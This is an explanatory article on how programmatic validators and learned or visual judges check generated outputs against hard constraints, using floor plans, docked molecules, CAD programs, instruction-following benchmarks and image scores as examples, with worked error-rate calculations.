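# Programmatic validators and learned or visual judges as ground truth for generated outputs with hard constraints

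## What is a hard constraint, and what would count as ground truth for it?

Generative models produce floor plans, machine parts, 3D scenes, images and computer code, and many of these outputs have to meet hard constraints. A hard constraint is a requirement that an output either meets or fails, with no credit for coming close. For example, a picture of five chairs fails if the customer asked for four. Developers who want to know how often a model meets its hard constraints usually have far more outputs than people can inspect, so they use automatic checkers. Some checkers are validators, which are programs that test stated constraints by fixed rules, measurement, execution or simulation. Others are judges, which are trained models that assess an output and return a verdict or a score. A visual judge works from images or video. Both validators and judges make mistakes, and people can count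 those mistakes only if they already know the right answers.

Suppose a client gives a model that designs small flats three hard constraints: no two rooms may overlap, every bedroom must have a door, and every corridor must be at least 0.90 m wide. The client would also like the flat to be pleasant to live in, but that is a matter of overall quality, which comes in degrees and on which sensible people differ. A plan with a 0.88 m corridor fails even if the flat would be pleasant, and a plan that meets all three constraints may still be unpleasant to live in.

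A low average violation can hide how many outputs break a hard constraint. *Generative Floor Plan Design with LLMs via Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Lara, Milios and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model trained to write floor plans as structured text, with each room as a list of corner coordinates. On plans with eight rooms, the overlapping area averaged under half a per cent of the floor. Yet 13 per cent of the plans had an overlap somewhere, even though the researchers generated ten candidates for each request and kept the one with the least overlap. With a single candidate, the figure was 26 per cent. The training reward also treated hard constraints differently from other requirements. Any overlap reduced the reward for the whole plan to zero, while a plan whose total area was 10 per cent off target still received 0.9 on the area term. To assess overall quality,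 the researchers showed 40 volunteers with no design experience pairs of real and generated plans and asked which seemed more realistic. On average, the volunteers preferred neither.

A score for matching the client's request can mislead in the same way. The usual score for floor plans, Compatibility, counts the edits needed to turn the plan's room connections into the requested ones. In *Where Generated Floor Plans Stop*, Shao (2026) ran fixed checks on room shape over the output of several published generators. For two of them, House-GAN and House-GAN++, Compatibility was little better than chance at predicting which plans would pass.

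### The requirement, the specification and the verdict

People use "ground truth" for three things: the requirement someone has in mind, the written specification of it, and the verdict a checker returns. In the corridor example, these are a home that people can move around in, the rule "at least 0.90 m", and the word "pass". The specification can leave out part of the requirement, and the checker can miss part of the specification.

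English building law shows how much a written rule can leave out. The Building Regulations require "reasonable provision" for people to gain access to a dwelling and use it, but give no width. NBS's *Approved Document M* (2015), the official guidance on this part of the regulations, sets a minimum clear width of 900 mm for every hall or landing in "accessible and adaptable" homes. However, a radiator up to 2 m long may narrow the corridor to 750 mm if it is not close to a doorway or at a turn. A doorway with a clear opening of only 750 mm needs 1,200 mm of corridor if people do not approach it head on. The definition of "clear width" also excludes thin skirting boards and shallow ducts above head height. Following the guidance creates a presumption of compliance but does not guarantee it, and a builder may comply in some other way.

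The rule "at least 0.90 m" is a shortened version of guidance that is itself one reading of the law. It passes a 0.90 m corridor with a narrow door in its side wall, although a wheelchair user may be unable to turn through it, and fails a corridor that narrows to 0.80 m beside a radiator, although the guidance may permit it.

Other information is lost between the specification and the verdict. A validator can measure only what the file contains, so it cannot check radiators if the file holds only room outlines. Low resolution can also introduce errors. Lara and colleagues took their training plans from RPLAN, a collection of about 80,000 real floor plans stored as images of 256 by 256 pixels, and they warn that converting these to measured outlines may add errors. If such an image spans 18 m, each pixel covers about 7 cm and a 0.90 m corridor is 12.8 pixels wide. The verdict then depends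 on whether the width is rounded to 12 or 13 pixels. A judge that looks at a rendered picture of the plan has to estimate the width from the picture.

Even a proof checker, which applies its rules without error, can accept a proof of the wrong statement. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of checkers' errors in the training of language models, explains that the proof checker Lean can certify that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended problem. One audit cited in the survey reported 4,833 issues across five benchmarks, including statements with no content and statements that nobody could prove.

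Sometimes there is no written rule to start from. No building code that Shao consulted limits how long and thin a room may be, so Shao set limits from real buildings such that the check would refuse 5 per cent of built plans. One refused plan has a kitchen of 1.30 by 4.57 m, whose short side is 0.285 of its long side, below the minimum of 0.304 for kitchens. The refusal is correct by the specification, but it is unknown whether it is correct by the requirement, because the kitchen was actually built and Shao did not test whether people would accept one like it.

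Social scientists have long had to measure things nobody can observe directly, such as democracy or media bias, and they keep the same levels apart. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) adapts one of their frameworks to generative AI. The framework has four levels, which are a background concept (everything people might mean by "accessible"), a systematized concept (an explicit definition), a measurement instrument and the measurements themselves. Separating them makes it clearer what a disagreement is about. Engineers can determine whether the program measures 0.90 m properly without settling whether 0.90 m is the right rule, which is a question for wheelchair users and architects.

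To assess a checker, researchers need a reference label, which is a verdict they treat as true. It usually comes from experts or from a defect the researchers planted. A planted defect is certain to violate the specification, but not necessarily the requirement behind it. For example, narrowing a corridor in a sound plan to 0.85 m breaks a 0.90 m rule, but may not defeat the rule's purpose. Human labels can reflect the requirement more closely, but annotators sometimes disagree. In *Verifier Choice is a Benchmark Design Variable*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) labelled 6,240 generated images whose prompts had stated a number, such as a dresser with six drawers. When two annotators both considered an image countable, their counts matched 98 per cent of the time. They disagreed mainly over whether blurred, cropped or malformed objects could be counted.

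### An older form of the question

Software engineers face the same difficulty when they run a program on a test input and have to decide whether the result is right. A procedure that makes this decision is called a test oracle, and the challenge of telling correct behaviour from incorrect is the test oracle problem. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) traces the term "test oracle" to work by William Howden in 1978 and classifies 694 later publications by where the oracle comes from.

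The largest group, with 317 publications, relies on a formal specification, as the corridor rule does. Another 245 derive the oracle from something else, such as an earlier version of the program or a known relation between results. Rotating a floor plan, for example, should not change the area a program computes for it, so an engineer can catch some errors without knowing the right area. A further 76 cover only failures that are wrong in any program, such as a crash. The equivalent for floor plans is a file that will not open. The last 56 cover cases where no automatic oracle exists and a person has to judge the output. Barr and colleagues call the human the final source of oracle information because people bring informal expectations and unwritten knowledge of the field.

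Their definitions carry over almost unchanged. They define ground truth as an oracle that always gives the right answer, and add that it "cannot be known in all but the most trivial cases". They still use the idea to describe what real oracles lack. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. In general, no oracle is both. They also allow an oracle to give no answer in some cases, or a probability instead of yes or no.

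A trained model can now take the place of the person in that last group. Such a judge is practical to run on every output, and it can apply criteria that no one has turned into code. But it is still an oracle in the engineers' sense, so one still has to ask whether it is sound and complete.

### From fixed rules to free verdicts

Validators and judges lie on a spectrum. Exact rules on structured data are at one end. Lara and colleagues' overlap check, for example, works on the coordinates of the room corners and involves no trained model. Checks that run or simulate the output come next. A test suite runs generated code, and a simulator might push a virtual wheelchair through the flat to see whether it gets stuck. These checks still follow fixed rules, though someone has to choose the test inputs or the size of the wheelchair.

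Further along, a trained model identifies what is in the output, and a rule determines whether it meets the constraint. For instance, a detector finds the chairs in an image, and a program compares their number with the number in the prompt. The rule is exact, but its result depends on what the detector found. At the far end, a model receives the plan or picture and a question, and answers freely.

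Some checkers are hard to classify under this distinction. Shao describes GreenPlanner, an evaluator trained on floor plans with labels for energy use and Chinese code rules, so a learned model stands in for written rules. Shao also discusses FloorPlan-LLaMa, which learned a preference score from architects' ratings, but its score does not show which rule a plan broke. Shao's own checker reports the first check that each plan fails, which makes a large difference to a designer who wants to repair the plan.

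A judge's verdict depends on both the model and the judging protocol, which includes the wording of the question, any examples, the views shown, whether the judge may reject an output as unjudgeable, and how a program parses the reply. In one of Li and colleagues' cases, the prompt required a dresser with six drawers, and human annotators counted six. A model also answered six when it had to give only a count, but it rejected the same image when the protocol allowed rejection. Li and colleagues conclude that a benchmark score is a joint property of the generator, the prompts, the checker, the protocol and the scoring rule.

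### Counting a checker's errors

Suppose a model generates 1,000 floor plans and each plan has a reference label. "Good" here means only that the plan meets all three hard constraints. The figures are invented for illustration.

| | Good plans | Bad plans | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker passes | 270 | 140 (false accepts) | 410 |
| Checker fails | 30 (false rejects) | 560 | 590 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

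A false accept is a bad output that the checker passes, and a false reject is a good output that the checker fails. In Barr and colleagues' terms, a sound checker has no false accepts and a complete one has no false rejects. The false accept rate, f, is the share of bad plans that pass, here 140 of 700, or 0.20. The false reject rate, r, is the share of good plans that fail, here 30 of 300, or 0.10. f is easily confused with the share of passed plans that are bad, which is 140 of 410, or 34 per cent. That share would grow if the generator got worse, even with the checker unchanged.

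A rule's error rate also depends on whether it is measured per room or per plan. A plan fails if any one of its rooms fails, so a rule that wrongly rejects 5 per cent of rooms rejects far more than 5 per cent of plans. Shao puts the figure at about 30 per cent of real plans, which matches the rate for plans with seven independent rooms (1 − 0.95⁷ = 0.30).

The table also assumes that every plan gets a verdict, but real checkers cannot always give one. Shao's checker cannot judge some plans, such as those with slanted walls, and counts them separately. How these plans are counted changes the result considerably. Real apartments from one collection passed more often than House-GAN++ plans by 12.1 percentage points when all plans were counted, by 5.5 points when Shao excluded plans that the checker could not read or build, and by 23.5 points when only plans that reached a verdict were counted.

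The checker in the table agrees with the reference label on 830 of the 1,000 plans. That sounds respectable until one notices that a checker that failed every plan would agree on 700. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance. The checker passes 41 per cent of plans and the reference label passes 30 per cent. If the two were unrelated, both would pass a plan 0.41 × 0.30 = 12.3 per cent of the time, and both would fail it 0.59 × 0.70 = 41.3 per cent of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 53.6 per cent, and

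κ = (0.830 − 0.536) / (1 − 0.536) = 0.63.

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. The checker that fails everything scores exactly 0.

Kappa depends heavily on the mix of outputs. On a broad sample of images, two human annotators in Li and colleagues' study agreed 94.3 per cent of the time on whether an image was countable (kappa 0.64) and 94.6 per cent of the time on whether it passed (kappa 0.84). Kappa was lower for countability because both annotators called the great majority of the images countable. If each had assigned the same share of "countable" labels at random, they would still have agreed about 84 per cent of the time. On a harder set of traffic-light images, agreement on countability fell to 85.6 per cent but kappa rose to 0.71, because only about half of those images were countable and chance agreement was much lower. Kappa also combines false accepts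 and false rejects, so anyone who cares more about one than the other needs f and r separately.

These two rates link the pass rate that a checker reports to the one that people want to know. Let H be the true share of good outputs and A the share that the checker passes. Passed outputs come from two places. Good outputs make up H of the total, and a fraction 1 − r of them pass. Bad outputs make up 1 − H, and a fraction f of them pass. Adding the two gives

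A = (1 − r)H + f(1 − H) = f + (1 − f − r)H.

With the figures from the table, A = 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.41, so a generator that succeeds 30 per cent of the time appears to succeed 41 per cent of the time. A generator that never produced a good plan would appear to succeed 20 per cent of the time, and a flawless one 90 per cent. A true improvement of 10 points would appear as 7. A reported pass rate can also be exactly right when many of the verdicts behind it are wrong. When H is two thirds, A is also two thirds, although the checker is wrong about 133 plans in every 1,000.

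Gupta and Joshi give the same relation in other symbols and identify the factor 1 − f − r as Youden's index. When it is zero, the checker passes good and bad outputs equally often, so A carries no information about H. When it is negative, better generators get lower scores. If f and r are known, solving the equation for H corrects the pass rate.

The relation between A and H holds for any single batch of outputs. Applying f and r from one batch to another also assumes that the chance of an error depends only on whether the output is good or bad, which is often false. Suppose one generator's bad plans mostly have corridors 0.88 m wide, and another's mostly have bedrooms without doors. A visual judge may miss most of the narrow corridors and catch most of the missing doors. Its false accept rate is then high for the first generator and low for the second, so their pass rates are not comparable.

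## How does a programmatic validator reach its verdict?

Most validators parse the output, normalise it, extract a quantity, apply a rule with some tolerance, and then combine the results of all the rules. The rule is often a simple comparison, such as whether 0.87 is less than 0.90. Producing the 0.87 takes more work, and a mistake there can change the verdict.

Suppose a model writes the plan of the small flat as a text file that lists the corners of each room. Parsing turns this text into data a program can compute with. A missing bracket can make parsing fail, and the validator then usually rejects the plan even if the layout was sound. Normalising puts equivalent outputs into one standard form, for example by converting millimetres to metres and treating "hall" and "corridor" as the same kind of room. Extraction computes the constrained quantity, here the corridor's width. The width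 of a rectangular corridor is its shorter side, but an L-shaped corridor needs a more careful definition, such as the diameter of the largest disc that can slide from one end to the other. The program then compares the width with 0.90 m and combines the result with those of the door and overlap checks.

### Margins

The comparison can produce a number as well as a pass or fail. For a constraint with limit L and measured value q, the signed margin is

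margin = s(L − q) / |L|,

where s is 1 for an upper limit and −1 for a lower one. The output meets the constraint when the margin is at least zero. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Building*, use this formula to check building structures that a language model has designed. For a corridor of 0.87 m and a minimum of 0.90 m, the margin is −(0.90 − 0.87)/0.90 = −0.033. The corridor is 3.3 per cent too narrow and fails.

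An output passes as a whole when its smallest margin is at least zero. Suppose the client also limits the floor area to 60 m²:

| Constraint | s | L | q | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor width at least 0.90 m | −1 | 0.90 | 0.87 | −0.033 |
| At least one door in every bedroom | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Floor area at most 60 m² | 1 | 60 | 57 | 0.050 |

The smallest margin is −0.033, so the plan fails. The average margin is slightly above zero, so a validator that averaged the margins would pass the plan. Spare floor area would then make up for a narrow corridor, and corridor width would no longer be a hard constraint.

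Some constraints need adapting to fit the formula. "Exactly five chairs" becomes an upper and a lower limit of five. A ban on overlapping rooms has a limit of zero, which the formula cannot divide by, so the program might divide the overlap by the floor area instead.

A validator's developers also have to decide how to handle meaningless or missing measurements. Jiang and colleagues' physics engine first tests whether the structural model is in static equilibrium and whether it accounts for enough of the building's mass in motion. If the model fails either test, the engine rejects it before checking any building-code limits. Such a test is a gate, a check that an output must pass before any other score counts. Missing measurements are harder to interpret because the fault may lie with the output or with the checking software. *Fixed-Dimensional Latent Flow for Generating Variable-Size 3D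 Molecules* (2026) counts a molecule as failed if the program cannot compute its energy.

### Tolerances and the order of the steps

With a tolerance of 0.05 m, the validator accepts any width from 0.85 m upwards, so the 0.87 m corridor passes. Whether it should pass depends on why the tolerance is there. Computers store most decimal fractions inexactly, so a program that subtracts 2.2 from 3.1 typically gets 0.8999999999999999. Without a tolerance, the validator would reject a corridor between walls at those two positions. A tolerance of a thousandth of a millimetre solves this and has no practical effect on the corridor's width. A tolerance of 0.05 m may be reasonable if the widths come from a coarse image and could be wrong by that much. But if the widths are exact, it replaces the client's 0.9 m minimum with one of 0.85 m.

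Tolerances can also grow with the size of the part. *DepthBenchCAD* (Yang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) checks programs that language models write to generate machine parts. A length may be off by 0.05 mm or 0.1 per cent of the reference length, whichever is greater, so a 20 mm edge may be off by 0.05 mm and a 200 mm edge by 0.2 mm. Angles may be off by 0.1 degrees and volumes by 0.5 per cent, but counts of features such as holes must be exact. A person reviews cases that fall within 90 to 110 per cent of a numerical threshold.

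The order of normalising and testing can also affect the verdict. If a program rounds widths to the nearest 0.1 m when it normalises the plan, the 0.87 m corridor becomes 0.9 m and passes. If it tests first and rounds only when it prints the results, the corridor fails, and the designer sees a width of 0.9 m reported as below the 0.9 m minimum.

### Text rules

Validators for text check properties that a short program can count or match. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a set of 541 prompts that each contain one or more instructions that can be checked this way. The 25 types of instruction include a minimum word count, a list of forbidden words, a ban on commas, and a requirement that the whole output be in JSON, a standard data format. The researchers avoided instructions like "write with a funny tone" because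 it is unclear what would count as following them.

Even these simple rules can fail a response that follows the instruction. One instruction tells the model to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake". If the model puts the sentence in bold, the raw text contains asterisks around it, and an exact comparison fails. IFEval therefore has a strict score, which tests the response exactly as the model wrote it, and a loose score, which also tests edited versions. The edits remove the asterisks, the first line (often something like "Sure, here it is:"), the last line, or any combination of these. This gives eight versions, including the original, and the response passes if any of them does.

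Keeping the original among the eight is important because another IFEval instruction asks the model to highlight a number of sections with asterisks. A validator that always removed asterisks before testing would fail every response to that instruction, including the correct ones.

Loose scoring corrects some false rejects but risks more false accepts. Zhou and colleagues point out that a response that breaks a word-count rule may satisfy it once the first line is removed. Loose scoring also checks each instruction separately, so a response can pass two instructions on two different versions of its text. For example, it might meet a word limit only if its last line is removed, but end with the required phrase only if that line is kept. The response passes even though no single version follows both instructions. Zhou and colleagues therefore use the loose score to complement the strict one.

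The strict and loose scores were close. GPT-4 followed every instruction in 76.9 per cent of prompts under strict scoring and 79.3 per cent under loose scoring, a difference of 13 prompts. For PaLM 2 S, a smaller Google model, the figures were 43.1 and 47.0 per cent. Counting each instruction separately made a bigger difference, raising GPT-4's strict score to 83.6 per cent. A prompt with three instructions fails if the model misses one, but the other two still count when instructions are scored separately.

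A response can follow all its stated instructions and still be useless, for instance if it is in the wrong language. *Jais 2* (2026), which describes a family of Arabic-centred language models, adds a check to IFEval's scoring that gives zero to any response that is in the wrong language, incoherent or very repetitive, however many explicit instructions it follows.

By 2025, some models with only 2 billion parameters scored over 80 per cent on IFEval. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) suspected that developers had fitted their models to its 25 instruction types. They built a successor, IFBench, with 58 new types and 300 prompts, and kept strict and loose scoring. One new constraint requires two statements for every question. Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, scored 82.4 per cent on IFEval but 28.9 per cent on IFBench. Leading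 models such as GPT-4.1 scored below 50 per cent on IFBench.

Some of this gap comes from difficulty rather than overfitting, because Pyatkin and colleagues deliberately included difficult constraints. But they also found more direct evidence of overfitting. A model trained on limits of, say, 20 to 40 sentences did worse on limits of 1 to 20 than a model trained on that range. Scores on IFBench have since risen a long way. In November 2026, Grok 4.3 led Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* with 83.3 per cent.

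### Chemical and geometric checks

Drug researchers use docking programs to predict how a small molecule, called a ligand, sits inside a protein. The usual test compares the predicted positions of the ligand's atoms with those in an experimentally determined crystal structure. A prediction counts as correct if the root-mean-square deviation, a kind of average distance, is at most 2 ångströms (ten-millionths of a millimetre). But a prediction can pass this test and still describe a molecule that could not exist, with stretched bonds or overlapping atoms.

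Buttenschoen, Morris and Deane (2023), in *PoseBusters*, released a validator for such errors. It loads the files into RDKit, a standard chemistry toolkit, which also supplies plausible upper and lower bounds for the distance between each pair of atoms. The paper lists 18 tests:

| What the tests check | Tests | Condition for passing |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | File loads; molecule passes RDKit's chemical checks | Yes or no |
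| | Formula, bonds and two kinds of spatial arrangement | Same as in the true molecule |
| Shape of the ligand | Bond lengths; bond angles | Between 0.75 of the lower bound and 1.25 of the upper bound |
| | Aromatic rings; double bonds | All atoms within 0.25 Å of a shared plane |
| | Distance between unbonded atoms | Above 0.8 of the lower bound |
| | Energy | At most 100 times the average of 50 generated shapes of the same molecule |
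| Fit with the protein | Distance to the protein and to two kinds of cofactor (other substances bound to it) | Above 0.75 of the sum of the two atoms' radii |
| | Overlap with the protein and the same cofactors | Below 7.5 per cent of the ligand's volume |

Normalising is also important when comparing molecules. Before comparing a predicted molecule with the true one, PoseBusters neutralises charges by adding or removing hydrogen atoms where possible. Docking software can change charges and hydrogen atoms unexpectedly, and these affect how a molecule's spatial arrangement is described. Without this step, the validator could report a different spatial arrangement when only a hydrogen atom had changed.

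Buttenschoen and colleagues set the tolerances from real crystal structures, much as Shao did from real buildings. For energy, an earlier study had set the maximum ratio at 7, so that 95 per cent of ligands in crystal structures passed. Buttenschoen's team chose 100, which rejected only one structure in each of their two test sets. This makes false rejects rare, but a molecule can be quite strained and still pass.

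Even with these generous limits, the tests changed which program ranked first. On 85 well-known cases, the deep-learning program DiffDock placed 72 per cent of ligands within 2 Å, ahead of the older program Gold with 67 per cent. When a prediction also had to pass every test, DiffDock fell to 47 per cent and Gold only to 64 per cent. TankBind, another deep-learning program, fell from 59 to 6 per cent. The individual tests also showed that TankBind often got the spatial arrangement wrong, Uni-Mol produced impossible bond lengths, and EquiBind put ligands where the protein already was.

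Newer generators do much better on the tests of the molecule alone. *SinAE* (2026) reports seven such tests on 10,000 generated drug-like molecules. The pass rate was at least 96.7 per cent on every test, but only 92.6 per cent of the molecules passed all seven. If failures on different tests were independent, 91.7 per cent would have passed all seven (the product of the seven rates), so molecules that failed one test were slightly more likely to fail another.

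PoseBusters has changed since 2023. Its documentation now shows 25 tests for a re-docked ligand, including whether all its atoms are connected and whether it overlaps with water molecules. Aromatic rings should be flat but many other rings should not, and the original tests could not catch a generator that flattened both kinds. According to the change log on Safety's *Posebusters* page, the developers added a test for rings that are wrongly flat, made it part of the default settings one version later, and in the next version narrowed it to simple six-membered rings. These changes took about two weeks, during which the same molecule could have passed, failed and passed again. In *FlowMol3* (2025), four generators all scored 100 per cent on the flatness of aromatic rings, but on the test for wrongly flat rings one scored 97.3 per cent and the others at least 99.6.

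The same validator can also be run with different limits. The default limits in PoseBusters' *Python API* are stricter than those in the paper. Bond lengths may be off by 20 per cent instead of 25, flat groups by 0.1 Å instead of 0.25, and the maximum energy ratio is 7 instead of 100. For clashes between unbonded atoms, the paper gives a tolerance of 30 per cent in its text but a limit of 0.8 in its list of tests. Later papers have used both versions. *Zatom-1* (2026) uses 0.8 of the lower bound, while *Fixed-Dimensional Latent Flow for Generating Variable-Size 3D Molecules* uses 0.7. Two heavy atoms at 0.75 of the bound would fail in the first evaluation and pass in the second. Readers therefore need the version and settings to interpret a claim that 95 per cent of molecules "pass PoseBusters".

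The order of a validator's steps can change its verdict. When a generated molecule comes out in several pieces, the *Fixed-Dimensional Latent Flow* evaluation runs its PoseBusters tests on the largest piece. Such a molecule fails a connectivity test if the validator runs that test before discarding the smaller pieces. If the test comes afterwards, every molecule passes it because only one piece is left.

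### Execution and simulation

Some constraints concern what an output does, so a validator has to run it. In software, the validator usually gives a program chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. A faulty program may never finish or may damage the machine, so validators typically run it in isolation with a time limit.

Yang and colleagues do this for machine parts. Each generated program must contain a function that takes a set of dimensions and returns a solid shape. The validator runs the function in a separate process, with a limit of 60 seconds for the first build, and measures properties such as the volume, the outer dimensions, and the position and radius of every circular edge. It then makes six checks in order:

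- The program finishes and returns a shape that the validator can measure.
- The shape is a valid solid with the right number of parts.
- Features such as holes have the right number, size and position.
- The shape changes as expected when a dimension changes.
- Dimensions, spacing and symmetry are correct.
- Higher-level relations still hold, for example that a pulley's hub and rim share the same centre.

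The validator repeats this for 16 sets of dimensions fixed in advance. A bracket may be correct at its original size but lose a hole when shortened, and measuring only the original would miss that error. The validator also records the stage at which a program failed and distinguishes testing-system failures from faults in the program.

Simulation extends this to physical behaviour. Jiang and colleagues' engine, for example, calculates how a building responds to the wind and earthquake loads in the relevant building code and compares the response with the code's limits. Checks on 3D worlds can inspect the positions and states of objects after a simulated action. In all these cases, a pass covers only what the validator tested. An output that passes with sixteen sets of dimensions may fail with a seventeenth, and a simulated building is only as realistic as its structural model and loads.

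### What a validator offers and what it needs

A validator gives repeatable verdicts if its version and settings stay the same, unless randomness affects its tests. PoseBusters' energy test, for example, compares a molecule with generated shapes, and programs usually generate such shapes with random numbers. A molecule close to the test's limit could get different verdicts on different runs unless the developers fix the random seed.

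When the output contains exact dimensions, a validator can measure them exactly. It can distinguish a corridor of 0.89 m from one of 0.90 m, which is very hard to do by looking at a picture of the plan.

Unlike a preference score, a validator can also identify which constraint was violated, as Shao's does. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) reports that an existing set of preference labels proved unreliable for testing checkers because a preferred response could still break a constraint. The researchers instead built a test set with a label for each constraint and a reason for each violation. A model can use such reasons to repair its own output.

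Most validators also take little compute to run. IFEval's rules are short programs, whereas human evaluation is slow and expensive. Simulation takes more compute. Jiang and colleagues allow 15 simulator runs per design, but their checks on beam proportions need no simulation, because the proportions follow directly from the dimensions.

A validator needs a fixed output format. A program that generates a perfect bracket will fail Yang and colleagues' first check if its function has the wrong name. Developers can make the parser accept variations on the format, but they then have to decide how to interpret each one.

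A programmatic validator also needs a complete specification, because it tests only what someone has written down. This affects which constraints researchers study. Pyatkin and colleagues kept only constraints they could easily pair with a Python function, and acknowledge that some therefore seem contrived. *FireBench* (2026), a benchmark for business uses of language models, describes IFEval's constraints as typically surface-level. A high score on such tests does not show that a model follows instructions that are harder to check.

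Finally, a validator needs access to the structure of the output, such as coordinates, bonds or code. Jiang and colleagues sometimes give their design system only a sketch or photographs of a building, but the physics engine always works from the building's true dimensions, which keeps errors in reading the picture separate from errors in the design. Outside a benchmark, there may be no record of these dimensions. If a client has only a picture of a flat, a person or a program has to find the corridor in it before a validator can check the corridor's width.

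## How does a learned or visual judge reach its verdict?

A visual judge can assess a flat from a picture alone, without anyone first recovering the coordinates. It converts the picture, and usually some text, into numbers, which its trained weights turn into a score or a reply. The judge has no line of code for the rule "at least 0.90 m", so a developer has to put the rule into the question or rely on the model having learned something like it from examples. Judges differ in what they compare and what they return, which affects whether a single violated constraint can change the verdict.

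### Similarity and distribution scores

Early automatic scores for generated images did not involve asking a question. CLIPScore, which dates from 2021, uses CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. CLIP converts the image into one list of numbers, u, and the prompt into another, v, so that an image and a fitting caption point in similar directions. The score is the cosine of the angle between them:

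cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

Narrowing a corridor by 3 cm barely changes u, and therefore the score. The score can also miss much larger errors. Chen, Ross and colleagues (2026) note in *Multimodal Language Models as Text-to-Image Model Evaluators* that CLIP treats a caption largely as a bag of words. This makes it unreliable on counts, positions and which colour belongs to which object. For example, "a red chair and a blue table" contains the same words as "a blue chair and a red table".

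FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, dates from 2017 and does not assess single images at all. An image-recognition network converts every image in a generated set and a real set into a list of features. FID then compares the averages (μ) and the spreads (Σ) of the two sets:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½).

A low FID means the generated images resemble the real ones as a group. A thousand plans with corridors 3 cm too narrow could have almost the same FID as a thousand correct ones, and because FID describes the whole set, it can't be used to identify a faulty plan. In *Visual Generation in the New Era*, a survey of image and video generators, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) consider FID and CLIP-based scores increasingly insufficient because current models produce convincing images that still fail on spatial structure and physical behaviour.

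### Rewards, ratings and choices

A reward model learns from people's preferences. *BaseReward* (2025) describes the usual construction. Developers take a pretrained language model, which may also accept images, and replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number, the reward. They then train it on pairs of outputs for which people have chosen the better one. In the standard formula, the probability that people prefer output A to output B is

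P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R_A − R_B)),

where R_A and R_B are the two rewards. If they are 2 and 1, the probability is 73 per cent. Rewards of 7 and 6 give the same probability, because only the difference counts. A reward of zero therefore has no special meaning, and nothing in the training sets a pass mark. The model also learns to penalise narrow corridors only if the people comparing the plans noticed them and cared. Even then, a bright living room may make up for the corridor.

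A simpler method is to ask a general-purpose model for a rating, such as a score from 1 to 10 for how well a plan meets the client's brief. This requires no training, and the developer can state the 0.90 m rule in the question. But the model has to find any violation, decide how much it matters, and combine it with everything else into one number. A score of 8 could mean that the plan breaks a hard constraint or that it is slightly dull.

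Models can also compare two outputs. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) uses a common format, in which the model receives the user's request and responses A and B, and is told to end with the letter of the better one. *Omni-Reward* (2025) adds a stated criterion and has settings with and without ties. A comparison doesn't need a consistent scale, but it cannot establish that either output is acceptable. If two floor plans both have corridors that are too narrow, the model still picks one or declares a tie.

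### Breaking the request into questions

Splitting a prompt into separate questions makes a judge more like a validator. TIFA, an early example, uses a language model to turn the prompt into questions with known answers. For "a red chair to the left of two tables", these might include whether there is a chair, whether it is red and how many tables there are. A second model answers the questions from the image, and the score is the share of correct answers. Davidsonian Scene Graph splits the prompt into smaller questions and records which depend on others. If there is no chair, the method skips the question of whether it is red, since any answer would be meaningless.

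VQAScore asks a model a single question, whether the image shows what the whole prompt describes, and uses the probability the model assigns to "yes" as the score. If the image fails one requirement, that probability may fall sharply, or it may hardly change if the prompt is long and the rest of the image fits.

Chen and colleagues compared these methods on 800 images from five older generators. People had rated each image from 1 to 5 for how well it matched its prompt. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the method ranked the images in the same order as people did.

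| Method | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.28 |
| TIFA | 0.46 |
| Davidsonian Scene Graph | 0.57 |
| VQAScore with its original, specially trained model | 0.71 |
| Generated questions, answered by Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.66 |
| VQAScore with Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.75 |

Part of the improvement comes from better models rather than better methods. The single question did better than the generated ones with Qwen3-VL-32B but worse with Molmo-7B. A high correlation does not show that a method can enforce a hard constraint, because the method could rank images well overall and still give a high score to one with six chairs instead of five.

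Separate questions do at least produce a separate verdict on each requirement, but the final score can bury it again. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *MDMR-Bench*, test generators that combine several reference images according to an instruction. Google's Gemini-3-Pro writes a checklist of yes/no questions for each case and then answers them for each output. The questions cover five aspects:

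| Aspect | What the questions ask | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Following | Does the image carry out the instruction? | 0.20 |
| Consistency | Do details match the reference images? | 0.25 |
| Composition | Do the parts fit together plausibly? | 0.25 |
| Minimality | Has the generator left everything else alone? | 0.20 |
| Quality | Is the image realistic and free of artefacts? | 0.10 |

Within each aspect, general questions and detailed questions each count for half. If Following has four detailed questions and the output fails one, the Following score drops by 12.5 points and the overall score drops by a fifth of that, to 97.5 per cent. If Quality has only one detailed question, failing it lowers the overall score by 5 points, so a small visual flaw can lower the score twice as much as a broken requirement.

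Requiring every answer to be "yes" solves this problem, but more questions then lead to more false rejects by the judge, much as more rooms in a plan lead to more false rejects by a rule.

### The input limits the verdict

Low resolution limits a judge as it does a validator. A floor plan that is 12 m wide and drawn 400 pixels wide has 3 cm per pixel. The required corridor is 30 pixels wide and the faulty one is 29, so the violation is one pixel. If the wall lines are several pixels thick, the answer also depends on where the corridor is taken to begin. Some models shrink the image first. The version of CLIP in Chen and colleagues' comparison works at 224 pixels, or 5.4 cm per pixel for this plan, so the violation is smaller than a pixel. Whether models can reliably read larger differences, such as the number of chairs in a picture, is a separate problem.

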